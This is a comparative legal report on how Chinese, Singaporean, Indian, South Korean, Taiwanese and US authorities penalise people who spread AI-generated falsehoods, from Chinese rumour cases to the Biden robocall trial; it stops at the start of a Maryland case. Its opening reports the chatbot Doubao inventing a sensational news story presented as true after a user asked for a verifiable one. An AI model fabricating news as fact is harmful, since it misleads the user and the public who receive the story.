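Police in Shehong, a county in Sichuan, had to apply the new wording in June 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *Police warn of criminal punishment for spreading fake AI-generated content*). A woman surnamed Dong had joined online groups that exchanged tips on earning money with AI writing tools. She asked Doubao, a chatbot made by the technology company ByteDance, for a recent news story about an act of bravery, specifying that it be "true and based on verifiable evidence" and have an extremely sensational headline. Doubao invented a story about a supermarket employee who disarmed a drunk man attacking people with a knife, and Dong posted it on Toutiao, ByteDance's news platform.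 She had earned 15 yuan (about $2) from nearly a year of similar posts.

Police acknowledged that Dong had believed AI-generated content was truthful, but still concluded that she had fabricated and spread false information, and gave her an administrative penalty. That is difficult to reconcile with a law against deliberately spreading rumours. Dong had mass-produced sensational stories for money, apparently without checking them, but such indifference to the truth is closer to recklessness than to intent. The penalty therefore makes sense only if "deliberately" refers to posting and not to the falsehood. Dong could have disputed that reading in an administrative review or in court. Few people would sue over such a small penalty, so courts may not settle the question soon.

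ByteDance made the chatbot and ran the platform, but Jiang reports no action against the company in either role. Rules from 2023 prohibit both providers and users of generative AI from generating false and harmful information, so officials had at least an argument for acting. Police tested more than 1,500 AI applications in the first half of 2026 and found and corrected over 30,000 security risks, according to Legal Daily's *今年以来全国公安机关共查处网络谣言案8000余起* (2026). But such inspections lead mainly to repairs, and police published no penalty against a developer for a particular false story.

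The Shanxi list has a similar case. A user surnamed Tian saw a headline about a road accident, pasted the link into an AI writing platform and published the result, which described a lorry crash that killed three people in Wutai county. Police found no such crash. Tian may have assumed that the tool had summarised a real report. The police did not name the tool or its operator.

In civil cases it matters much less whether the user believed the AI, because carelessness can be enough for liability. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) describes a Beijing court's March 2026 ruling against a user who had posted AI-made videos about a livestreaming host who had died. The videos falsely claimed that the host had relied on pills and alcohol to work and had been pressured to stream 15 hours a day. The user had not labelled the videos or cited sources. The host's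 agency sued for damage to its reputation. The court held that people must verify AI-generated content before publishing it, and ordered the user to apologise and pay compensation.

### Rumours about companies

Companies watch for falsehoods about themselves, preserve the evidence and report it to the police, who can then act fast. On 27 June 2026, Dongpeng Beverage publicly denied a video, between ten and twenty seconds long, that showed its founder waving away a bottle of his own drink. Two days later, police in Shenzhen's Nanshan district announced the criminal detention of the video's maker, a 39-year-old man surnamed Luo who worked in online media. The video seems to have grown out of a joke. The founder of a motorcycle company that Dongpeng sponsors said he had once asked a Dongpeng vice-president whether she had ever drunk a bottle that somebody else had paid for, and she had said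 no.

Police did not name the offence. Article 291-1(2) does not apply because no emergency was involved. The most likely offence is damaging a company's commercial reputation, which carries up to two years in prison and requires heavy losses or other serious circumstances.

Carmakers are frequent targets. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Videos Lead to Legal Action Against Xiaomi Defamers* (2026) reports that two people received administrative detention and fines over AI-made crash videos after the electronics and car company Xiaomi complained to police. Two weeks later the ministry published 14 cases of rumours about businesses. In one, a man in Henan had posted an AI-made video of a car crash on the video platform Douyin. In another, a man in Guangxi had made fake videos of a crash and of a company's head. These may be the two people in the Xiaomi case.

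The same list includes a man in Jiangsu who claimed that a company's genuine video of a drifting car was AI-generated, and that an autonomous vehicle had hit a street cleaner. Police did not report that he had used AI. His case shows an advantage of offences that do not require the use of AI, since they also cover people who falsely call real footage fake. Most of the people in the 14 cases received administrative penalties and one faced criminal charges, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026).

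### Article mills

Police have been harsher with groups that produce false articles in bulk. In Shanghai, two people used AI to write false articles about companies including Xiaomi, NIO and Volvo, and published 700,000 posts through thousands of accounts. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake News Targets Chinese Car Companies, Leading to Arrests*, another AI-written summary, states that authorities charged them with illegal business operations.

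This offence normally punishes people who trade without a required licence. The 2013 interpretation by China's top court and prosecutors extended it to anyone who publishes information online for payment, knowing it is false, if this disrupts the market. For an individual, the threshold is turnover of 50,000 yuan or illegal income of 20,000 yuan. The basic maximum is five years in prison, with longer sentences for especially serious cases. The charge suits article mills because police can add up bank transfers and don't have to prove that any article caused a panic. They do have to prove that the publishers knew the information was false, and two people cannot have read 700,000 posts. Orders from a client who wanted bad news about a rival would be much better evidence. If the two earned money only from clicks, it is less certain that they were publishing "for payment" under the interpretation.

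An earlier case involved a rumour about a four-year-old girl who had gone missing in Shanghai. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake News on Missing Child Incident Leads to Arrests* (2024) describes how a group linked to a technology company spread AI-made stories about her through more than 100 accounts. Police arrested 12 people.

In Sichuan, a group led by a person surnamed Yang recruited part-time workers to publish AI-generated articles. After Guangzhou restricted the use of electric bicycles in December 2023, the group claimed that the city was about to ban food delivery, which alarmed delivery riders. The group came under criminal investigation. But scale and commercial motive do not always lead to a criminal case. A media company in Changsha used AI to invent a 65-year-old fruit seller who faced a fine of 1.4 million yuan for trading without a licence, and police detained two employees for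 three days, according to Sixth Tone.

Fake reviews have also reached the civil courts, as the Hangzhou government's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026) describes.

### Action against accounts

In February 2026, China's internet regulator penalised 13,421 accounts and had more than 543,000 items removed in a campaign against unlabelled AI content, TechNode reported. The items included invented incidents and impersonations of public figures. A regulator can act on this scale because it does not have to identify the person behind an account, prove what they knew or, if the label is missing, prove that the content is false. The figures do not separate AI-generated falsehoods from harmless unlabelled pictures, or show how many accounts were permanently closed.

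The regulator also protects institutions from embarrassment. *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* (Jiang, 2026) reports that in June the regulator announced penalties against accounts that had used AI to make false military stories. One account invented a pregnant woman weeping over a husband who had died on a military mission. Another showed a person in uniform aiming a gun at the camera and threatening to shoot. The regulator said such content misled the public and damaged the military's image.

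### National totals and prison sentences

Chinese police handled more than 8,000 online rumour cases between January and 9 July 2026, or about 42 a day (Li, 2026, *今年以来全国公安机关共查处网络谣言案8000余起*). The Ministry of Public Security did not publish how many involved AI or how many were criminal. The total very probably includes administrative cases, because in the same announcement the ministry described 1,900 hacking matters as "criminal cases" but the rumours only as "cases".

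Prison sentences for AI-made rumours are very hard to find. In the clearest example, Sixth Tone reports that two people, surnamed Zhang and Chen, were each sentenced to 13 months. In May 2023 their media company had used AI to make a video of a huge fire at an industrial zone in Shaoxing, near Shanghai. The company had made several other AI videos to earn money from traffic. Sixth Tone does not name the offence, but a factory fire is the kind of emergency that Article 291-1(2) covers. The sentences are well below that article's basic maximum of three years, but much longer than the ten days that the administrative system allows for one rumour.

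National court statistics don't show whether such sentences are rare. The Supreme People's Court's work report for 2025, delivered in March 2026, mentions that courts punished online rumours but gives no number, although it does for telecom fraud cases (41,000) and cases of assisting cybercrime (25,000). Courts closed 36 million cases of all kinds in 2025 and put about 11 million judgments and other documents online, so many AI rumour verdicts could exist without being public.

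According to the same report, courts acquitted 294 people in 2025 and closed about 1.56 million criminal cases. A suspect who reaches trial will almost certainly be convicted, so the most important decision is the earlier choice between an administrative and a criminal case. Police largely make that choice themselves and publish little about their reasons.

### What "typical cases" can show

Chinese authorities publish what they call typical cases to educate and deter the public. "Typical" here means instructive, not randomly selected or representative.

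The three ministry lists from August and November and the Shanxi list contain 43 separate cases, counting Xing's once. Four of them, about 9%, were criminal. This is not a reliable estimate of how often police treat AI rumours as crimes, because many of the 43 cases did not involve AI, and police may have picked severe cases as a warning or trivial ones to show that they notice everything. The lists also leave out rumours that police failed to trace, and probably cases that a review or a court later overturned.

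The lists are much better evidence of what police consider punishable. They show that someone can be penalised for a false story about school uniforms, and that police don't require a large audience or a profit. The entries also show the reasons officials want the public to accept. But they are short police accounts that don't include a reply from the person accused.

Officials justify the penalties mainly by public panic and interference with rescue work. Shanxi's regulator added that AI-made content is realistic and spreads quickly. The argument is strongest during a real disaster, when a false notice can send people the wrong way or waste rescuers' time. However, there is little published evidence for it. Global Times reported that the altered typhoon notices from Shenzhen had affected relief operations, but did not explain how. The telephone calls to the park at Zhangjiajie are more concrete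 evidence of disruption.

Free-speech groups object more to who decides what is fake than to punishing people for fabricating reports of floods. Human Rights Watch's 2015 warning about vague wording also applies to the AI rules. Hamilton noted that the deep synthesis provisions ban material that harms the nation's image or disturbs "economic or social order", without closely defining these categories. Local officials may also have an interest in denying an accident. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading rumours after he had warned colleagues about a SARS-like illness. They withdrew the reprimand that March, after Li had died of Covid-19. Later that year, a Shanghai court sentenced the citizen journalist Zhang Zhan to four years in prison over her reports from Wuhan. She was convicted of picking quarrels, the offence that police had suspected Hong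 of.

Defenders of the police can reply that the AI cases are different, because anyone can check whether a bridge, a night market or a workshop is intact. A story about swapped exam papers is harder to check, because the public depends on the authorities' own investigation. The justification based on panic and rescue work also applies to only four of the ten cases in the November list, those that concerned a physical danger, or to five if plastic in school uniforms counts. The others mainly affected the reputation of the police, an exam system, an entertainer, a politician and an unnamed government department.

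## Police records from India, Singapore and other countries

Most Chinese police notices stop at detention. In Singapore, reporters followed a comparable case from the first false report to the sentence.

### The crocodile in Pandan Reservoir

On 20 August 2026, Ye Lin, a 30-year-old landscaper from Myanmar, told a colleague that he had seen a crocodile in Pandan Reservoir, which Singapore's rowers and canoeists use. He had photographed the water and used a generative AI tool to add the crocodile (Chua, 2026, *5 weeks’ jail for man who used AI to create fake image*). He worked for a contractor of PUB, the national water agency, which received the picture the same day. PUB and the National Parks Board suspended all water activities for two days, searched the reservoir and hired a specialist to track the animal.

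PUB put the picture through AI checks, but the results were inconclusive. Ye Lin used the AI tool again to convince his supervisor that the picture was real. He confessed only after a PUB employee found screenshots of the AI chat on his phone.

Police arrested him on 22 August, and prosecutors brought two charges on 29 September. *Man charged over fake image of crocodile at Pandan Reservoir* (Tan, 2026) reports that one was for sending a message he knew to be false, which carries up to three years in prison, a fine of S$10,000 or both. The other was for obstructing justice, which carries up to seven years in prison. He had allegedly deleted the picture and the history log of Google's Gemini app from his phone the day after sending the image.

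TechRadar's *Singapore man faces 10 years in jail for AI crocodile picture* added together the maximum sentences for two alleged offences. A judge would have had to impose both in full, one after the other, to reach ten years. The maximum was seven years for the alleged cover-up and three for allegedly making the fake.

Ye Lin pleaded guilty to the false-message charge in November. He said he had made the image for amusement and had not expected so much trouble, according to CNA's *Man pleads guilty after AI-generated crocodile image sparks search at Pandan Reservoir* (2026). On 3 December the court sentenced him to five weeks in jail. It took the obstruction charge into consideration, which in Singapore means the charge can affect the sentence but does not lead to a separate conviction.

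The charge prosecutors chose requires only that the message was false and that the sender knew it. The Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act has a higher maximum penalty but would have required them to show likely harm. Ye Lin sent the picture to one person, and others passed it on, presumably because they believed it. Neither Chua nor Tan reports any action against Google or the people who passed the picture on.

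### Arrests around the Delhi protests

Indian police also act within days, but they often do not say which law they are using. On 3 October 2026 demonstrators gathered near Jantar Mantar, Delhi's usual protest site, to oppose a revision of the electoral rolls. Police detained people who refused to leave. Three women who identified themselves as journalists then complained that officers had manhandled and sexually harassed them. The same day, a clip of a man in police uniform abusing a woman began to circulate, presented as security-camera footage from the protest.

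*Delhi* (2026), a story from the news agency ANI published by webindia123, reports that police concluded the clip was AI-generated and arrested a 24-year-old man from Palwal, in the neighbouring state of Haryana. The man reportedly told officers that he was an independent journalist and had made the video to provoke protesters into attacking the police. Police seized his phone, planned to hold him for more questioning and began looking into his funding and possible accomplices. The officer who spoke to ANI did not name an offence.

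The Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that the AI material showed a particular assistant commissioner assaulting a woman journalist. Hindustan Times' *Haryana man, 24, arrested for deepfake CCTV image of cop harassing journalist* (2026) reports that the police social media team found reels and posters on Instagram and Facebook.

The reported confession carries little weight in court because Indian law generally bars confessions made to police officers, so prosecutors would need evidence from the phone or the accounts. They would also have to address the real complaint women had made about the conduct the clip depicted, since a fake recording of an assault doesn't show that no assault took place. The defence could argue that the clip illustrated a true allegation, though that would be hard to maintain if the man had presented it as genuine footage.

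Police were also investigating a falsehood about themselves. They had already rejected claims that officers assaulted women at the protests, according to Free Press Journal's *'Baseless & Misleading'* (2026). On 5 October, when the arrest over the AI material became public, they also detained journalists who were demanding an FIR about the alleged harassment, including one of the complainants, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). By 14 October police had registered an FIR against a journalist who had accused the assistant commissioner of sexual assault. The FIR was based on the assistant commissioner's complaint and accused her of casteist remarks, obstruction and defamation, according to Free Press Journal's *Jantar Mantar Protest Row Deepens As Delhi Police Registers FIR Against Journalist* (2026). Her own complaint was still under enquiry.

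Police looked beyond critics of the government. *Delhi Police register 10 FIRs, arrest five over alleged assaults* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that by 18 October they had identified more than 37 accounts that had allegedly spread misleading content about the protests, 17 of them purportedly linked to right-wing groups. Identifying an account is a much smaller step than arresting its owner. Police had also arrested five people, but over alleged assaults on protesters.

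### Other Indian cases from 2026

A month before the Delhi arrest, police in Haryana arrested two people over a violent picture involving a police officer. CINA Radio's *Haryana Police Arrest 2 For Creating Violent AI Image Of Cop* (2026) reports that the two allegedly made the picture with an AI chatbot and a mobile phone, and that it then circulated as a real incident. The report does not specify the offence or the outcome.

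In July, police in Surat, Gujarat, arrested a 25-year-old fashion video creator one day after a post went viral. It was a "heartfelt tribute", with a photograph, to a girl at Jantar Mantar during an earlier student protest. Police said no such incident had happened and that the post was meant to spread rumours and incite hostility, according to Prokerala's *Gujarat Police nab video creator for sharing doctored social media content* (2026). They called the post fabricated but did not say whether AI was involved. The use of AI makes no difference under a general false-information offence.

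Politicians can get a case opened quickly. On 22 November Nitin Nabin, president of India's governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), gave a speech in Chandigarh, and a video soon spread in which he seemed to make controversial remarks about China, Pakistan and India's Tejas fighter aircraft. A BJP delegation complained to Delhi Police the next day, and by 24 November the force's cyber unit had registered an FIR, according to Prokerala's *Delhi Police lodge case over AI-generated video of BJP chief Nitin Nabin* (2026). The party asked police to identify the accounts that had spread the video, so investigators probably had no suspect yet.

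In September a 25-year-old woman complained that someone had used AI to put her into an explicit picture with Prime Minister Narendra Modi, which was displayed at a protest. Police registered an FIR, according to The New Indian Express' *Case lodged after woman alleges her morphed photo used* (2026). The Delhi High Court ordered the picture's removal and gave the woman police protection (Jha, *Matter not of one lady but about PM*, 2026). Indian police have also named a Meta executive in an FIR, but most of their cases concern users.

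### The Amit Shah video of 2024

During India's general election in April 2024, a video seemed to show the home minister, Amit Shah, promising to abolish quotas in education and public jobs for disadvantaged castes and tribes. In the original speech, Shah promised to end a quota for Muslims in the state of Telangana. The clip seems to be real footage that was cut and rejoined, which doesn't require AI, though many people called it a deepfake.

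Delhi Police opened a case after complaints from the BJP and Shah's ministry. Police in several states then arrested people, most of whom worked for the opposition Congress party, including a national social media coordinator in Delhi and five party workers in Hyderabad. Police also summoned the chief minister of Telangana, a Congress politician, for questioning. Courts soon released the main suspects on bail, the coordinator within a week. It is unclear whether any of them has stood trial.

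The case shows how one clip can lead to several investigations. A post is visible everywhere in India, so police in different states can each register an FIR about it, and a suspect may need bail in more than one place. They can ask the Supreme Court to combine the cases, but that takes time and a lawyer.

### Elections in South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea relies far more on removing posts than on arresting people. Its National Election Commission found 388 deepfake posts that broke election law before the parliamentary election of April 2024. Before the presidential election of June 2025 it found about 10,500, even though that campaign was shorter. The commission asked platforms to take down nearly all of them. In May 2025 it reported three people to the police, including a YouTuber who had posted pictures of a candidate in prison uniform.

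The increase probably reflects both better tools and a more thorough search. The South Korean ban also covers labelled material, so the 10,500 posts didn't necessarily deceive anyone. Many may have been crude jokes or flattering pictures made by supporters.

Police still investigate some users. In early 2024 they looked into a video in which President Yoon Suk Yeol seemed to admit that he was incompetent and corrupt. As in the Shah case, someone had rearranged real footage. The person who made it could fairly call it satire because the original title said the confession was imaginary, but copies circulated without that title, and viewers could have taken the speech for real. Yoon's party complained to the police, and a regulator ordered platforms to block the video.

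Taiwan added an election deepfake offence in 2023, with a maximum of seven years in prison. It also gave candidates a quicker route, which lets them ask the police to examine a suspicious recording and demand its removal if the police find it is a deepfake. The platform then has two days to act. This route depends on forensic checks giving a clear answer, which they did not do in the crocodile case.

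Proving that a recording is fake doesn't identify who made it. In August 2023 Taiwanese news organisations received anonymous emails with a recording in which the presidential candidate Ko Wen-je appeared to criticise a rival, Lai Ching-te. The justice ministry's Investigation Bureau concluded that the recording was very probably a deepfake, but did not announce an arrest with the finding.

### How these cases compare with China's

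China's law as written requires more harm for a criminal conviction than the laws of most of these places, because the disorder must be serious and must actually have happened. Singapore's false-message charge requires no harm, likely harm can be enough in India, and South Korea's election ban depends on timing and realism.

However, Chinese police can use administrative detention when a case does not meet the criminal threshold. Singapore's police have no equivalent for a fake photo, so Ye Lin was tried in court and convicted. In China, the same picture might well have led to a shorter detention, imposed without a judge.

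The rules on custody before trial differ even more:

| Place | Who must approve custody, and when | Limit on custody during the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| China | Prosecutors, after up to 37 days | Two months after formal arrest, with possible extensions |
| India | A magistrate, within 24 hours | 60 days for most offences of this kind, after which the suspect can get bail |
| Singapore | A magistrate, within 48 hours | The court decides case by case |
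| South Korea | A judge, after an application within 48 hours | 30 days before indictment |
| Taiwan | A judge, after an application within 24 hours | Four months before indictment |

Ye Lin was first charged 38 days after his arrest. Singapore's police could not have held him that long on their own authority, whereas Chinese police could have held him for almost all of that time. But an early hearing does not guarantee release. An Indian magistrate can return a suspect to police custody for up to 15 days, and Delhi Police planned to request this after the October arrest.

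Five of the six Indian cases, counting the Shah video, involved falsehoods about police or politicians. About three in ten cases on the Chinese ministry's November list did: Han's pictures in police uniform, Sun's story about a seizure of smuggled goods and Xing's copy of a Taiwanese politician. The comparison is weak evidence of what people fake, because Indian newspapers choose stories that interest their readers and the Chinese ministry is unlikely to publicise rumours about the country's own leaders. It does suggest that Indian police have to investigate falsehoods about their own force or the politicians who oversee it more often than Chinese police do.

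### For and against fast arrests

India has good reason to fear rumours. In 2013 a video that supposedly showed a Muslim mob killing two Hindu youths spread around Muzaffarnagar, in Uttar Pradesh, shortly before riots that killed more than 60 people. The footage was several years old and came from Pakistan. In 2018 mobs killed more than 20 people after messages on WhatsApp and elsewhere warned of child kidnappers. These rumours spread without AI, but a video generator would now let anyone produce such a clip on demand, with local street signs and the right uniforms.

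Police who wait for a laboratory report may also lose evidence, because suspects can delete it in the meantime. Ye Lin deleted his chat history within a day, and only the screenshots he had forgotten exposed him.

These arguments support acting fast, but not necessarily detaining anyone. An arrest does not remove a video that thousands of people have already copied. Takedowns do that better, and India sets a three-hour deadline for official removal orders. Police can also seize a phone without keeping its owner in custody. Detention helps most when the suspect is likely to keep posting during a riot or to warn accomplices. Delhi Police alleged something close to this in October when they claimed the man wanted to provoke attacks on officers, but they based that claim on what he supposedly told them.

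Section 35 of India's criminal procedure code requires police to have a specific reason, such as a risk that the suspect will destroy evidence, to arrest someone for a crime with a maximum sentence of seven years or less. Otherwise they should send the suspect a notice to appear for questioning. The rule covers the main false-information offence, which carries up to three years. In November 2026 a court in Mumbai ruled that police had broken section 35 when they arrested a Delhi man over AI-altered photos of a Bollywood actress, and released him, according to Mid-Day's *Mumbai* (2026). The case concerned obscene photos rather than misinformation, but the same rule would protect someone accused of faking a political video, although a judge could apply it in this case only after the arrest.

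Critics also worry that police will treat mockery as deception. In May 2025 Indonesian police arrested a student in Bandung over an AI-made picture of President Prabowo Subianto kissing his predecessor, Joko Widodo. Few viewers probably thought the picture was real. Police released the student within days, after a public outcry. The Yoon video is a harder case because its maker labelled it, but copies circulated without the label. A rule that punishes only people who intend to deceive would protect the maker but might not protect someone who removed the label.

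A weak case can last for years. In 2012 police in Kolkata arrested Ambikesh Mahapatra, a chemistry professor, for forwarding a cartoon that mocked the chief minister of West Bengal. Mahapatra got bail the next day and was never convicted, but a court did not end the case until January 2023, almost eleven years after the arrest. Suspects in the Indian AI cases of 2026 could face a similar wait, and those who criticise the police or the government would have a strong reason to stay quiet in the meantime.

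## Criminal trials and their verdicts

Ye Lin pleaded guilty in Singapore, so prosecutors did not have to prove their case at trial. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Steve Kramer, the American political consultant behind the robocalls that imitated President Biden. A federal regulator and a group of voters won separate cases against him over the same calls.

### The calls

Kramer, who owned a firm that specialised in getting people to vote, admitted most of the facts. He wrote the script, including Biden's favourite word, "malarkey". On 20 January 2024 he sent the script to Paul Carpenter, a street magician in New Orleans, who made the recording with software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150. The next evening, two days before the state's presidential primary, the company Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls for Kramer in about an hour, according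 to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024).

The fake Biden urged Democrats to "save your vote for the November election" and said that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump. Voting in a primary does not affect anyone's right to vote in November. The caller ID showed the mobile number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. At the end, a different voice invited people to call the same number to be taken off the call list. Sullivan had received 11 calls by eight o'clock that evening.

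### The charges

In May 2024, state prosecutors charged Kramer with 13 felonies and 13 misdemeanours, one felony and one misdemeanour for each voter they named, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024). Eleven of the felony charges and eleven of the misdemeanour charges went to trial. The prosecutor persuaded a judge to set cash bail at $10,000, according to the Free Speech Project at Georgetown University.

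Neither offence mentions AI. The New Hampshire General Court's *Bribing; Intimidation; Suppression* defines the felony as "knowingly attempting to prevent or deter another person from voting" on fraudulent, deceptive, misleading or spurious grounds. Because an attempt is enough, prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had stayed at home, so Kramer's remark to reporters that Biden had won the primary easily was no defence.

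New Hampshire's misdemeanour of impersonating a candidate dates from 2003 and carries up to a year in jail. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Impersonation of Candidates*, it applies to anyone who places a telephone call and "falsely represents himself or herself as a candidate for office".

| What the state had to prove | Prosecution | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| **Voter suppression:** an attempt to deter someone from voting | Recipients testified that they took the message as advice not to vote | The message did not tell anyone not to vote, and the primary was only a straw poll |
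| Misleading grounds or information | A vote in January does not use up a vote in November | The message was opinion and commentary on a party dispute |
| Knowledge | Kramer hid his part in the calls | He wanted to warn the public about AI |
| **Impersonation:** the caller represents himself as someone else | The voice and the catchphrase were Biden's | The message never gave Biden's name |
| That person is a candidate for office | Voters could write Biden in, and he won | Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary |

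### The trial

The impersonation charge fit the facts poorly. Its wording suits a live caller who claims to be the candidate, but Kramer never spoke to anyone, and another company placed the calls. Prosecutors alleged that he was legally accountable for other people's conduct, and they could reasonably argue that a famous voice identifies a speaker as well as a name does. But jurors also had to accept that Biden was a candidate, even though he had not put his name on the ballot.

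Biden had stayed off the ballot because of a dispute within his party over the primary calendar. At his request, the Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its traditional early place, and it threatened not to seat the state's delegates at the national convention, though it later dropped the threat. Kramer therefore argued that the primary was a meaningless poll and that he had not interfered with an election.

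Prosecutors asked Judge Elizabeth Leonard to exclude that argument as irrelevant and confusing. She refused because Kramer's understanding of the dispute was relevant to his motive and intent, according to Ramer's Associated Press report, *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire*. She accepted as fact that the state had held its primary as the law defines it, but jurors were free to disagree. The defence then called New Hampshire's secretary of state, David Scanlan, who testified that the primary existed to elect delegates and that the national party decided whether to accept them, according to Litterst's *Secretary of State Scanlan testifies in trial*.

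The straw-poll argument is legally weak, since the statute protects voting and doesn't require a party to honour the result. It is stronger as evidence about Kramer's state of mind, because someone who sincerely thought the votes didn't count might not have seen himself as depriving anyone of a vote. The defence lawyer, Thomas Reid, also used the argument to tell a New Hampshire jury that the real "brazen attack on your primary" had come from the national party.

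Kramer's other explanation was that he often got calls from people who used AI in campaigns, and he wanted to frighten lawmakers into regulating it. He told jurors it would be "my one good deed this year". This motive doesn't rule out the intent the statute requires, because the most convincing way to show that a fake president can keep voters at home is to try to keep them there. The prosecution pointed out that he had paid Carpenter through his father's account, invented a client's name in an email to a company involved in the calls, and contacted the authorities only after Carpenter had publicly identified him.

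Sullivan's evidence helped both sides. Kramer told her months later that he chose her number because she would alert the police and the media, a choice that someone staging a demonstration might make. She testified that she did not believe him, according to Newsday's *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden*. He also told investigators that people are more likely to answer a call from a local number.

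On 13 June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 charges. Ramer inferred in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that jurors had accepted the defence's arguments, but juries do not explain their verdicts. The felony acquittals are harder to explain than the others, because the message was misleading and plainly about whether to vote. Doubt about Kramer's intent seems the most likely reason, but some jurors may have been angrier with the party than with him.

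The verdict binds no other court, so prosecutors could charge another caller with the same felony, but they cannot try Kramer for it again. Charging him federally with conspiracy against rights would also be difficult, because he has said publicly that neither Carpenter nor the calling company knew his plans. In 2023 a federal jury convicted Douglass Mackey of that offence for posting fake advertisements, made without AI, that told Hillary Clinton's supporters they could vote by text message. An appeals court overturned the conviction in July 2025 because the government had not proved that he joined a conspiracy.

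New Hampshire has since made it a felony to make or spread a deepfake of an identifiable person for purposes such as harassing, defaming or financially harming them. The law took effect in January 2025, too late for Kramer's case. It might not have applied to him anyway, since he could have argued that he did not intend to harm Biden.

### The $6 million fine

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act, a federal law that bans sending misleading caller information with intent to defraud or cause harm. The FCC wrote in its order that a violation is "not dependent on the content of the call". The law would not have applied if Kramer had displayed his own number, however convincing the voice, but it would have applied if he had read a true statement in his own voice and displayed Sullivan's number to get her harassed.

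The falsity of the calls mattered only as evidence of intent. The commission listed three false messages that the calls conveyed: that Biden had recorded the message, that voting in January would cost people their vote in November, and that calling Sullivan's number would remove them from the call list. It also found that Kramer had intended to harm Sullivan by sending her a stream of confused callers. That finding did not depend on the election, so the straw-poll argument would not have rebutted it.

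AI affected only the size of the fine. The commission started from its usual $1,000 per call and doubled it because the conduct was intentional, egregious and substantially harmful. It also cited the misuse of AI to clone the president's voice as a reason for a large penalty. It applied the $2,000 rate to the 3,000 calls its staff had checked, for a total of $6 million. The same rate for all 9,581 calls would have come to about $19 million. The legal maximum was $14,067 per violation.

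Kramer confirmed by email that he had received the proposed fine but did not contest it, so nobody tested these findings. One commissioner, Nathan Simington, dissented. He had announced that he would oppose all of the agency's fines until it was clear that the agency could impose them without a jury.

Kramer said during his trial that he would not pay the fine, and he was still refusing in December 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The commission cannot seize the money itself, but it can refer an unpaid fine to the Justice Department, which would have to sue him. He could then contest the facts in court.

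### The carrier that paid

Lingo Telecom put some of the calls onto the telephone network. American carriers must attach a digital signature to calls showing how sure they are of the caller's number. The highest grade, A, means the carrier knows the customer and has established that the customer may use the number. Lingo gave an A to 3,978 of the calls, according to the FCC's *Order* (2024).

Lingo's customer was Life Corporation, which shared owners with Voice Broadcasting. Life had certified that it checked its own clients' numbers, and Lingo relied on that certification, its earlier research on Life and their 16 years of business together. Lingo did not check whether Kramer was allowed to use Sullivan's number.

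The commission first proposed a $2 million fine. Lingo objected that it had played no part in producing the calls and that the regulator was imposing new rules retroactively (Ramer and Swenson, 2024, *Fake AI-generated Biden robocalls orchestrator faces $6m fine and criminal charges*). In August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more thoroughly. It admitted the facts about the signatures, but only for the commission's civil enforcement. The breach did not depend on what the calls said or whether AI generated the voice.

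Lingo is the only party known to have paid a government penalty over the calls, though it was less involved in the falsehood than Kramer, Carpenter or ElevenLabs. It had a specific technical duty, and a regulator could use the call records to check whether Lingo had met it.

### The voters' lawsuit

The League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and three New Hampshire voters sued Kramer and the three telephone companies in federal court. The companies settled, according to Free Speech For People, which represented the plaintiffs. Kramer ignored the case, so the court entered a default judgment, treating the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true.

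He told the press he hadn't responded to the voters' civil suit because a jury had already acquitted him on 22 counts. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), by a magistrate judge, explains that the acquittal did not help him because the voters relied on different statutes and on the lower civil standard of proof.

The statutes also suited the facts better. One New Hampshire law forbids misrepresenting the origin of a political call, so it did not matter whether Biden was a candidate in the primary. Another requires recorded political messages to identify who is behind them and who is paying for them. The synthetic voice could matter only to the claim under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the 1991 law on automated calls, and an ordinary recording would also have broken that law. The fourth claim, under the Voting Rights Act,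 concerned an attempt to intimidate or coerce voters.

All three voters had realised that the call was fake, and they all voted. They still won because three of the statutes set fixed sums for each violation. The magistrate added $500 under the telephone law to $2,000 under state law, then tripled the total because Kramer had acted knowingly. On 21 November 2025 the judge ordered him to pay each voter $7,500 and banned him from similar conduct nationwide. Kramer said he would not pay this either.

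The decision is less of a "critical precedent" than a League official claimed. No defendant was contesting the case by the end, the magistrate relied on the FCC's uncontested findings for evidence of Kramer's knowledge, and the court assumed without deciding that private citizens can sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act. The ban may matter more, since a court could punish Kramer for contempt if he organised such calls again.

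### The maker of the voice

The state did not charge Carpenter or ElevenLabs, the FCC did not fine them, and the voters did not sue them. Carpenter had made several AI voice imitations for Kramer, including one of Senator Lindsey Graham, according to a CNN report on ABC17 News. A month after the calls, he told a television network about the Biden recording. He also said that Kramer had asked him to delete their emails.

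The felony requires a knowing attempt to deter voters, and Kramer said that Carpenter did not know how he would use the recording. Prosecutors could still have argued that the purpose was obvious from the script Carpenter read, in which a fake president told Democrats to save their votes. Carpenter was also much more valuable as a witness than as a defendant, because he had exposed Kramer.

Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, traced the audio to ElevenLabs' software within days. ElevenLabs then suspended the account responsible, according to an unnamed source cited in Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024).

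### A faked principal in Maryland

Four days before the Biden calls, a recording spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, seemed to disparage Black students and Jewish people. Dazhon Darien, the school's athletics director, had created the recording. Eiswert had recently told him that the school would not renew his contract.

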